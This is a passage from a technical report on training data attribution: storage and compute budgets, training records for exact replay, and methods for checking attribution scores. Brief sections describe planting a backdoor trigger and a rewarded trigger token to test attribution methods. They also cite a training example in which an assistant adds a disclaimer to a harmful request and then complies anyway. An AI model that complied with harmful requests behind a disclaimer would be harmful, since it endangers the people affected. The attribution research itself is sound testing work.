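| HyDRA | $pT+np$ | $npT$ | $np$ |

The computation entries use different units. For the two retraining methods, Hammoudeh and Lowd count a whole training step as one unit of work, however large the model is. Leave-one-out retraining is therefore much slower than influence functions, even when $nT$ is smaller than $np$.

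The TracIn entry is for the worst case, where every step uses the whole training set. With minibatches of $b$ instances, the computation is $bpT$. If the program uses each instance only once, $bT$ equals $n$ and the total is $np$, about the same as computing the gradients in the original run. TracInCP with $k$ checkpoints needs less storage than TracIn ($kp$ numbers) but more computation ($knp$), because it scores every instance at every checkpoint.

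With HyDRA, the developer can delete the old parameters once the program has computed a vector for each training instance, which leaves only $np$ of its storage entry. If each instance appears once, this is still $b$ times as much as $pT$, since every step produces one new set of parameters but $b$ gradients. Recording gradients is practical only because sketches of length $d$ reduce $np$ to $nd$.

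### A worked budget

Suppose a developer plans to train a model with a billion parameters on ten million instances, using each instance once in minibatches of 100. Training then takes 100,000 steps. At 2 bytes per parameter, one copy of the parameters takes up 2 gigabytes.

The next table measures computation in runs, where one run means computing the gradient of all ten million training instances once. The sketches are 1,024 numbers long.

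| What the developer keeps | Storage | First test instance | Each later test instance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters from every step | 200 TB | 1 run | 1 run |
| 20 checkpoints | 40 GB | 20 runs | 20 runs |
| 20 checkpoints, with cached sketches at each | 450 GB | 20 runs | 20 gradients |
| Every training gradient, uncompressed | 20 PB | 1 gradient | 1 gradient |
| Sketches recorded during training | 20 GB | 1 gradient | 1 gradient |
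| 20 checkpoints with optimizer state, for exact replay | 120 GB | 1 to 5 runs | 1 to 5 runs |
| 1,000 models trained on random halves of the data | 2 TB | 1,000 forward passes | 1,000 forward passes |
| Final model only | 2 GB | about 1 run | about 1 run |

The cached sketches take 410 gigabytes and the checkpoints take the other 40. An investigator has to compute all the training gradients for the first test instance, so it makes sense to sketch and save them then if a second test instance is at all likely. This also applies to the final model, where one set of sketches takes 20 gigabytes and reduces each later query to one gradient and ten million short dot products.

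The main problem with uncompressed gradients is reading them. At 10 gigabytes per second, reading 20 petabytes takes 23 days, while reading 20 gigabytes of sketches takes two seconds. Even with compressed gradients, reading can take most of the query time. *LoRIF* reports that loading the stored vectors took 96% of the time for LoGra's queries on GPT-2.

Storing the vectors $a$ and $b$ that enter each layer's gradient loses no information, but a text needs one pair of vectors per token. In a layer with 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs, a passage of 512 tokens takes almost 2 million numbers, compared with 2.4 million for the full gradient. Saving much space with language models therefore requires a lossy projection.

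Exact replay takes the equivalent of about one training run for first-order TracIn scores and three to five runs for leave-one-out influence. With Adam's running averages, each saved state takes 6 gigabytes instead of 2. Many programs store these numbers at 4 bytes each, which doubles the size, and rounding them to save space makes the replay inexact. Working backwards also requires temporary storage. If REPLAY divides each block of steps into ten, it holds at most 50 states at once, or 300 gigabytes. The number of states grows only with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a run of a million steps would need 60.

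The thousand models trained on random halves of the data can be used for any test instance, but training them in advance takes as much computation as 500 full runs. Gunn's scheme also mainly requires computation. Storing the roughly 10,000 directions needed for an error of 0.01 would take at least 20 terabytes, a tenth of the space needed to keep the parameters from every step.

### How long the sketches should be

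Sketches of 1,024 numbers are probably too short for reliable scores. They take 2 kilobytes per instance, and even one of the smaller LoRIF stores for GPT-2, at about 19 kilobytes per passage, reached a linear datamodeling score of only 0.14. The score rose to 0.21 at 77 kilobytes per passage and 0.34 at 2.4 megabytes. When the researchers kept the long projections but left out the low-rank compression of each gradient, the store took 10.6 megabytes per passage and scored 0.388, practically as good as EK-FAC.

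For ten million instances, these four sizes would take about 190 gigabytes, 770 gigabytes, 24 terabytes and 106 terabytes. The last is more than half the storage needed to save the parameters from every step. These figures are rough, because a larger model may need longer or shorter sketches than GPT-2. Still, a developer who wants useful scores from recorded gradients will probably need hundreds of gigabytes rather than 20.

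### Matching the record to the questions

The questions people will want to answer matter more than the storage budget in deciding what to store, because some kinds of record are useless for some questions, however much is saved. To find out when a model learned a behavior, or how much a stage of training contributed to it, an investigator needs the parameters from that time, either from checkpoints or from a replay of training. Sketches made at the final model can't replace them. To find out which training instances the final model is sensitive to, an investigator needs only that model and the training data.

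A copyright complaint usually falls between these two. The question is whether this particular model would have produced the passage without certain documents, and an exact replay gives the best available estimate. If an exact replay isn't possible, the gradients recorded for data value embedding still reflect when the model trained on each document. SOURCE needs only a few checkpoints, but it estimates the average over possible runs.

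The number of test instances also matters, as does whether they arrive together. In the worked budget, scoring one test instance during a replay takes one extra gradient per step, or 100,000 in total, which adds 1% to the run. If test instances arrive one at a time, each needs its own replay, and about 20 replays use as much computation as building the TracInCP cache. If they arrive together, one replay can score them all. Scoring 100 test instances doubles the replay's computation, and scoring about 1,900 brings it to that of 20 training runs. An investigator who can wait and batch questions may save more computation that way than by switching to a method that uses less.

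Computing leave-one-out influence by exact replay takes as much compute as 20 training runs after four to seven test instances, because each instance needs a separate backward calculation. In Ilyas and Engstrom's comparison on CIFAR-10, MAGIC took about 15 minutes on an A100 GPU for one test image, and TRAK and EK-FAC were 20 to 100 times slower. But the time for TRAK and EK-FAC hardly grows with the number of images, so they presumably become faster than MAGIC at between 20 and 100 images.

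For 500 separate complaints, exact replay would take 1,500 to 2,500 runs. SPELL, Chen and colleagues' method, could estimate all the scores from a fifth as many backward passes, but in their tests this roughly halved the linear datamodeling score. If a wrong answer would have serious consequences, as in a lawsuit, it seems better to replay a few important cases exactly. For a first look through thousands of user reports, cached sketches should be good enough for choosing which documents to read.

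The time it takes to build the store matters less when there are very many queries. On OLMo-3-7B, LoGra's store took 68 hours to build and 13 minutes to search for each batch of 1,000 queries. The larger LoRIF store took 72 hours to build and 8 minutes to search, so it saved time only after 46 batches. On Apertus-70B, the most accurate LoRIF store needed 295 batches to make up for its longer preparation. EK-FAC, by contrast, took 20 hours on GPT-2 for every batch of 487 queries, on top of 7 hours of preparation, so it is worth using only when there will be few batches and accuracy justifies the wait.

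The developer should check before training whether a run can be repeated exactly. A simple test is to run the first few hundred steps twice and compare the parameters bit by bit. Stopping one of the two runs halfway and restarting it from a checkpoint makes the test more useful. *Paper-Faithful Federated Learning* (2026), which concerns models trained across many separate devices, recommends comparing interrupted and uninterrupted runs because a badly restored run can finish normally with the error unnoticed. If the results differ and the developer can't fix the cause, the storage is better used for more checkpoints and longer recorded sketches.

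Most of these trade-offs disappear for a fine-tuning run on a few thousand instances. Even five times the computation of such a run is small, so a developer can keep the starting model and a complete log, then replay the training when a test instance comes up.

### The minimum record

Storing the items below is enough to run every method that works from checkpoints and, if the computation is deterministic, to replay training exactly. The sizes are for the worked budget, with 1,000 tokens per training instance and 4 bytes per token.

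| Item | Size | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Training data as the model saw it | 40 GB | Every gradient calculation needs it |
| Order of the instances | 40 MB | It shows which steps used each instance |
| Random seeds | a few bytes | They fix the initial parameters and all random choices |
| Learning rate at each step | 400 KB | It determines how far each gradient moved the parameters |
| Code, settings and software versions | a few MB | A replay has to perform the same calculations |
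| 20 checkpoints with optimizer state | 120 GB | They give the earlier parameters and places to restart |

Everything except the data and the checkpoints fits in less than 100 megabytes, so there is no good reason to leave any of it out. The difficulty is making sure the record is complete.

"As the model saw it" means after filtering, removing duplicates and splitting the text into tokens. A link to a public dataset isn't enough, because its owner may change the data. A hash (a short fingerprint that changes if the data change) may not be enough either. *Paper-Faithful Federated Learning* points out that its own run records contain a hash of the list that describes the dataset, and this hash doesn't detect changes inside the data files. The records also give the code's version number, which doesn't cover edits the programmer hadn't yet committed. A developer can avoid both problems by saving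 a copy of the tokens and of the code itself.

Developers can recover the order of the training data from a log or from random seeds. *OPEN-1B* (2026) describes a language-model training run that was designed for outsiders to audit and that uses seeds. One random-number generator picks the source of the next document, such as web pages or code. Others shuffle the files within each source and the documents within each file, using seeds that include a hash of the source's name. Python's built-in hash of the same text normally changes each time a program starts, so the developers used SHA-256, which always gives the same result.

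Language-model programs often join documents and cut the result into windows of fixed length. To restart mid-run, OPEN-1B therefore also saves how many documents it has used from each source, the exact state of the generator that picks the sources, and the leftover text waiting to go into the next window. An explicit log takes up 40 megabytes but is still worth keeping, because it will work even if the data-loading code no longer runs in ten years. It should record which documents went into each window, or nobody will be able to connect a high-scoring window to its author.

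Seeds alone don't guarantee identical parameters. The *Technical Manual for Toolkit for Confidence-Corpus Consistency, Corpus Absorption and Rule Learning* (2026) warns that repeating a fine-tuning run with the same seeds reproduces its data exactly but not necessarily every trained weight, because the software doesn't force the GPU to use deterministic operations. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) lists what to record to reproduce a finished model's output bit for bit, and much of it also applies to training. The list includes the versions of the GPU driver and mathematical libraries, the type and number of GPUs, how the program divided the model among them, and the number format. Even a complete record doesn't guarantee an exact replay, but it helps an investigator find out why a replay failed.

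Some of the checkpoints should come from early in training. In the Pythia experiments of *Capturing the Temporal Dependence of Training Data Influence*, choosing better data only within the first 4% of training gave about half the benefit of doing it throughout. In the worked example, a run of 100,000 steps with 20 evenly spaced checkpoints, that period would end before the first checkpoint at step 5,000. A developer could save the initial parameters and perhaps five checkpoints in the first 5,000 steps, and spread the rest over the remaining steps. The earliest checkpoints are less suitable for TracInCP, but an investigator can leave them out of the sum.

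### Omissions that can and cannot be repaired

Anything that depends only on the final model and the training data can be computed after training. This includes the stores for LoGra and LoRIF, curvature estimates and most newer shortcuts. *Distilling Diffusion Score Discrepancy for Efficient Training Data Attribution* (Liu, Serrà and colleagues, 2026) starts from a finished diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step. It trains a small network to turn the model's internal activations into a vector of as few as 768 numbers per image, so that ranking images by vector similarity approximates the rankings of a slower gradient-based method. The vectors keep most of that method's accuracy and reduce the computation per query by four to five orders of magnitude. For ten million images, they would take about 15 gigabytes.

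With a complete replay record, one more training run can supply missing checkpoints, longer sketches, or gradients for a layer that the program didn't record. If a checkpoint was saved without the optimizer state, a replay from the first step can rebuild it, since Adam's running averages start at zero. If the 20 checkpoints include the optimizer state, 20 groups of machines can replay the stretches between them in parallel and produce first-order TracIn scores in about a twentieth of the time. The backward calculation for leave-one-out influence, however, has to go through the stretches one after another.

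Some omissions do little harm even when the run can't be replayed exactly. An investigator can usually reconstruct the learning rates from the settings, unless someone changed them by hand during the run. TracInCP and SOURCE work without a record of the data order, although without it nobody can tell which step used a particular document. If the developer lost the seed for the initial parameters but saved a checkpoint at step 0, the checkpoint works just as well. Nothing can replace a lost seed for dropout, which switches off random parts of the network, so losing it rules out an exact replay.

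Failing to keep the training data is the worst omission. A developer might delete documents because a licence expired or someone asked to have their personal data removed. Sketches recorded during training would still produce scores for those documents, but each score would refer to a numbered entry whose text is gone. A hash can confirm that a copy found elsewhere is the same text, but it cannot recreate the text.

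A developer also can't repair a training program after the run if the program wasn't smooth enough for exact derivatives to predict the effect of removing data. Replaying the run would reproduce its erratic response to small changes. The remaining option is to retrain without the documents in question, which takes about one run per group of documents, regardless of the number of test instances.

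## Checking an attribution and recognising its failures

An attribution method that doesn't work still ranks the training examples, and those at the top often look plausible. *LoRIF* measures both the apparent relevance and the effect of top-ranked examples on OLMo-3-7B. One method it tests ranks training examples by how closely the model's internal activations on each one resemble its activations on the test instance. A language model rated this method's top examples more relevant than those from LoGra, another attribution method (2.83 against 2.49 on a five-point scale). But one more training step on the activation method's top examples raised the probability of the answer by only 0.14%, compared with 0.55% for LoGra's. Reading the top examples is therefore a poor test of an attribution. A better test changes the training data or trains the model further, and the right choice depends on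 what the scores are meant to measure.

### Matching the check to the question

To find out how one particular model would have turned out without a training instance, the investigator retrains it with the same initial parameters, random choices and minibatches, leaving out only that instance. Deleting the instance from the list of training data would move every later instance up one place and change most minibatches. In its leave-one-out test, *LoRIF* instead removed the passage from its minibatch, which shrank from eight passages to seven, and left the other minibatches unchanged. It also switched off dropout and forced the GPU to use deterministic operations. The program should still divide the sum of the seven gradients by eight, since dividing by seven would give the remaining passages more weight.

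Repeating the run once with nothing removed is a useful check. Any difference in test loss between the original and repeated runs comes from rounding or an incomplete record, and the investigator can't reliably measure effects smaller than this difference.

Other questions concern the training procedure, such as whether to drop a data source from the next model, and answering them requires averaging over several seeds. *A Bayesian Approach To Analysing Training Data Attribution In Deep Learning* (2023) reports that random initialisation and minibatch composition change even the measured effect of removing an instance, and recommends treating each score as a distribution. If the test loss has a standard deviation of 0.1 between seeds and removing an instance changes it by 0.01, it takes about 200 pairs of independent runs just to bring the random error down to the size of the effect. *Better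 Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) points out that removing a group of instances usually gives a more stable measurement.

Further training with and without an instance can check an estimate of the finished model's sensitivity to that instance. Wei and colleagues found two ways to make this check less noisy. They subtract a small share of the instance's loss from every minibatch, so it doesn't matter which minibatch would have contained it. They also compare each result with the average over all the runs that left out an instance, because comparing it with further training on the full dataset left an error that changed between epochs.

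TracIn influence describes what happened in the original run, so retraining on other data cannot confirm it. An investigator who can replay that run can measure the test loss before and after a sample of steps and compare the changes with the scores.

### How many runs a linear datamodeling score takes

The linear datamodeling score (LDS) tests a whole set of attribution scores at once by using them to predict how models trained on random subsets of the data will behave. With $M$ subsets and $R$ seeds for each, it takes $MR$ training runs. *Intriguing Properties of Data Attribution on Diffusion Models* (2023) used 64 subsets and three seeds, or 192 models. Vary and colleagues trained 12,000 image classifiers and 16,000 small language models and published the results, so other researchers can test new methods on the same problems without retraining the models.

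For a single test instance, the random error of a weak correlation is about $1/\sqrt{M}$, where $M$ is the number of subsets, so 100 subsets give an error of about 0.1. Averaging over many test instances reduces this error but doesn't eliminate it, because they all share the same retrained models.

The number of seeds limits how high a score can go. Even a method that perfectly predicted the average result for each subset would score below 1, because the measured results contain random variation that no prediction from the data can match. Let $\lambda$ be the variance of the model's output between seeds, divided by the variance of its average output between subsets. Vary and colleagues give the relation

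$$\rho_{\text{measured}} = \frac{\rho_{\text{true}}}{\sqrt{1+\lambda/R}}$$

The noise ceiling is the measured score when $\rho_{\text{true}}$ is 1. Their median estimates of $\lambda$ give these ceilings:

| Model and training data | $\lambda$ | 1 seed | 5 seeds | 20 seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-9, CIFAR-10 | 3.43 | 0.48 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| BERT, QNLI (question answering) | 0.19 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 1.00 |
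| GPT-2, WikiText-2 | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.99 |

The formula is for ordinary correlation, but rank correlations differed from it by at most about 0.02 in the experiments. A method that scores 0.40 on CIFAR-10 with five seeds would score about 0.52 without the noise. Scores from two papers that used different numbers of seeds are therefore hard to compare.

Vary and colleagues also describe two corrections that give the same information from fewer runs. The first corrects for noise, which they estimate from the disagreement between two seeds per subset. It reproduced the usual five-seed score with two to five times fewer runs. The second removes a small-sample bias in rank correlations. On CIFAR-10, it made 32 subsets as accurate as 96.

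Fixing all the seeds, as Ilyas and Engstrom do, removes all the noise. One run per subset is then enough and the ceiling is 1, but the result applies only to one particular model.

LDS can be low even when most of the scores are good. *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* notes that a single score that is far too large can spoil a prediction, because each prediction is a sum over the whole subset. It makes sense to check the few largest scores before rejecting a method.

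### Models that are too large to retrain hundreds of times

Training on 500 subsets that each hold half the data takes as much computation as 250 full training runs. For its larger models, *LoRIF* therefore used the tail-patch score, which takes only one further training step per test instance. On GPT-2, the tail-patch score and the LDS agreed closely for gradient-based methods and less well for the ranking by activations. The tail-patch score is a reasonable substitute for the LDS, but it tests only the top of the ranking and measures only the finished model's sensitivity.

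Testing one specific claim takes far fewer runs. The investigator can retrain once without the suspected documents and once without the same number of other documents. The second run is necessary because a smaller dataset usually means fewer training steps, which can change the test loss by itself. *LoRIF* reports a GPT-2 experiment that removed the top-ranked 1% of training passages for each of ten test passages and, separately, the bottom-ranked 1%. Perplexity, which is higher when a model predicts a text worse, rose by an average of 2.9 without the top passages and fell by 0.7 without the bottom ones. Both sets of models trained for the same number of steps, so shorter training can't explain the difference.

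For the largest models, even two more pretraining runs are impractical. Developers can run the same test on a smaller model or on a fine-tuning stage, but they have to assume that the result carries over.

### Simple rankings that an attribution should beat

Researchers often avoid retraining by planting a known cause, such as wrong labels, and checking whether attribution finds it. This works as a test only if simpler methods can't find the cause equally well. Two useful controls rank training instances by the length of their gradients, ignoring the test instance, and by their similarity to the test instance.

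Nautiyal ran such controls for Traceprop and found that the attribution methods were no better than gradient length at finding wrong labels. Each method was scored by the probability that it ranked a mislabelled example above a correct one, so 0.5 is chance. Self-influence and gradient length both scored 0.795, since they always give the same ranking here. Adding the curvature adjustment from TRAK lowered the score to 0.781. Ranking by loss alone scored 0.705, so gradients were still useful here.

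Nautiyal also planted a backdoor, a trigger that makes the model misbehave. Similarity between internal activations found the planted examples better than every attribution method did. An explicit trigger is probably easy for a similarity search to find. Nautiyal gives no figures for this experiment because the run failed one of its own checks.

A third negative result came from fine-tuning Pythia-160M on SST-2, a dataset of film-review sentences. The LDS was 0.070 for Traceprop, 0.065 for LogIX and −0.014 for random scores. Nautiyal estimated the noise ceiling from ten subsets as 0.167 ± 0.321, so the test couldn't distinguish the methods. With only ten subsets, chance alone would produce an error of roughly that size.

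Nautiyal's explanation is that a pretrained model already partly solves the task and hardly depends on any single fine-tuning example. That may be partly right, but Ilyas and Engstrom reached 0.97 on a fine-tuned Gemma-2B with every seed fixed. Fine-tuning data can evidently measurably affect a pretrained model, and noise may have caused much of the problem on Pythia-160M.

Similarity also needs a control, because gradients can be similar for reasons such as sharing the same kind of answer. In *Form Over Content In Gradient-Based Data Attribution Methods*, Kim, Jung and colleagues (2026) rewrote the questions from five benchmarks in seven answer formats, such as true/false and multiple choice, and compared the gradients across eight language models. Different benchmarks with the same kind of answer had an average cosine of about 0.4 after a correction for noise, compared with about 0 for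 the same benchmark with different kinds of answer.

The same pattern appears in training data that LESS, a published method, selected by gradient similarity. When the target was a multiple-choice test, LESS selected examples with single-letter answers at 3.7 times their share of the data. This may not be a mistake, since training on the right format can improve a test result. But an investigator who wants to know where a model learned a fact should check that the top-ranked examples score higher than examples in the same format on unrelated subjects.

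### BehaviorTrace

In October 2026, Nautiyal, who also developed Traceprop, released BehaviorTrace, a set of programs for testing attribution in reinforcement learning. In its experiment, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, learned to answer the made-up word "frobnitz" with "QZXBT" through 200 steps of ordinary fine-tuning on ten examples. Reinforcement learning then strengthened the association.

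At each of 1,000 steps, the model wrote four responses to each of four prompts. The training algorithm, GRPO, compares a response's reward with the rewards of the other three responses to the same prompt. During the first 200 steps, a random half of the responses earned a large bonus if they contained "QZXBT". The responses that earned the bonus, about 9% of the total, are the known cause of the habit.

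Nautiyal had checked this cause in an earlier, closely matched experiment. Retraining without the rewarded responses reduced the share of 20 test prompts that produced "QZXBT" by 35, 15 and 30 percentage points in three runs. Removing the same number of randomly chosen responses made no difference. The earlier experiment applied the bonus throughout training, so it is only indirect evidence about the main one.

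To test attribution, Nautiyal ranked all the responses by their influence on producing "QZXBT", took as many from the top as there were rewarded responses, and counted the share that really had the bonus:

| Ranking | Seed 0 | Seed 1 | Seed 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GAS | 0.404 | 0.383 | 0.421 |
| TracInCP | 0.402 | 0.392 | 0.413 |
| Simplified TRAK | 0.399 | 0.384 | 0.415 |
| Gradient length alone | 0.422 | 0.396 | 0.385 |
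| Chance | 0.094 | 0.094 | 0.086 |
| Highest possible | 0.582 | 0.572 | 0.551 |

The attribution methods did 4.1 to 4.9 times better than chance, but that doesn't show they succeeded. Gradient length alone, which uses no information about "QZXBT", did 4.2 to 4.5 times better than chance and beat all of them on two of the three seeds.

The explanation is that GRPO compares the four responses to a prompt with each other, so they contribute nothing to the gradient if they all earn the same reward. The bonus created differences in reward, so steps with rewarded responses tended to have larger gradients. The program also stored only one gradient per step, which gave all 16 responses in a step the same score. The methods could therefore find which steps trained the model, but not which responses taught it the habit. In the early steps that changed the model, between 43% and 47% of responses had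 the bonus, and every method, including random ranking, came within about three percentage points of that share.

Nautiyal then computed a separate gradient for each response. The training logs held only hashes of the original responses, so this analysis had to use new responses generated from a saved checkpoint.

By that checkpoint, 82% to 93% of the responses contained "QZXBT", so a response without it was unusual. Ranking responses by their probability under the model identified the habit at least as well as any gradient method. After Nautiyal adjusted for this, GAS scored 0.486, 0.624 and 0.629 on the three seeds, where 0.5 is chance, and gradient length scored 0.726, 0.524 and 0.737. Generating new responses from the seed 1 checkpoint lowered the GAS score from 0.624 to 0.526. A researcher with only one run could have concluded either that GAS works or that it doesn't.

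The gradient of the "QZXBT" tokens alone consistently had a positive cosine similarity, between 0.11 and 0.30, with a target built from real responses that contained them. The similarity was near zero or negative when the target put "QZXBT" at the start of an invented reply. An investigator should therefore use the model's actual output as the test instance wherever possible. Nautiyal treats the result as only a lead for attribution to individual tokens, because the experiment used just one trigger token.

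An earlier version of the program had a worse fault. It saved only the first 65,536 entries of each gradient, which covered about 43 rows of the table that turns tokens into vectors. The rows for the trigger tokens weren't among them, so the scores were meaningless, even though the program ran normally and produced a ranking. The corrected version compresses the whole gradient into 65,536 numbers. To catch such a fault, an investigator can check that the parameters for a word in the test instance affect the stored record.

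The experiment covers one small model, one training algorithm and one artificial habit that a plain text search would find almost perfectly. It is good evidence that these measurements can mislead, but weaker evidence about habits with no fixed wording, such as flattery, where attribution would be more useful.

### Symptoms, causes and remedies

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The same training instances top the ranking for unrelated test instances | Long gradients, often from wrong labels or outliers | Divide by gradient length and rank again |
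| The top-ranked instances share only a format | Similar answer formats give similar gradients | Compare with other instances in that format |
| Instances known to be responsible score near zero | The model predicts them confidently, or the record omits the relevant parameters | Divide by gradient length, and check what the record covers |
| All instances in a minibatch get the same score | The program stored one gradient per step | Compute separate gradients from a checkpoint |
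| The ranking changes with the checkpoint | Noise, or influence that changed during training | Compare neighbouring checkpoints and average over several |
| No method beats chance | Too few retrained models, or little dependence on the data | Estimate the noise ceiling and add runs |
| A replay ends at different parameters | A missing seed, non-deterministic operations or an unrecorded restart | Find the first saved checkpoint that differs |

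*RelatIF* (2020) describes the first of these problems for influence functions, and *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) reports it again. *RelatIF* corrects for it by dividing a training instance's influence by the size of the change that instance makes to the parameters. This favours instances that matter for the test instance in particular over those that change the model's predictions everywhere.

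A training example sometimes ranks first for many test instances for a good reason. *LoRIF* describes a training example for OLMo-3-7B in which the assistant adds a disclaimer to a harmful request and then complies. The example ranked first for many questions on sensitive subjects, though it shared little wording with them. *LoRIF* suggests that the model had learned a general pattern of adding a disclaimer and then complying. Before dismissing such an example as an outlier, an investigator should check what the test instances have in common and measure the effect of training on the example.

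Rankings can also differ between checkpoints because a training instance's influence really does change during training. Gradual drift over the run is probably due to the model's learning, while jumps back and forth between neighbouring checkpoints are more likely to be noise, which averaging should reduce. Vary and colleagues found that scores from two independently trained models were usually enough to predict how much averaging over more models would improve accuracy.

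When a replay fails, the size of the first difference is a clue to the cause. Tiny differences that grow steadily suggest rounding, while a sudden large one suggests wrong data, a wrong seed or a restart. One of Nautiyal's BehaviorTrace runs had silently resumed from an interrupted attempt and mixed checkpoints from both. The run passed a simple test of whether the model had trained. Nautiyal excluded it after a check for leftover checkpoints and a count of the responses exposed the problem.
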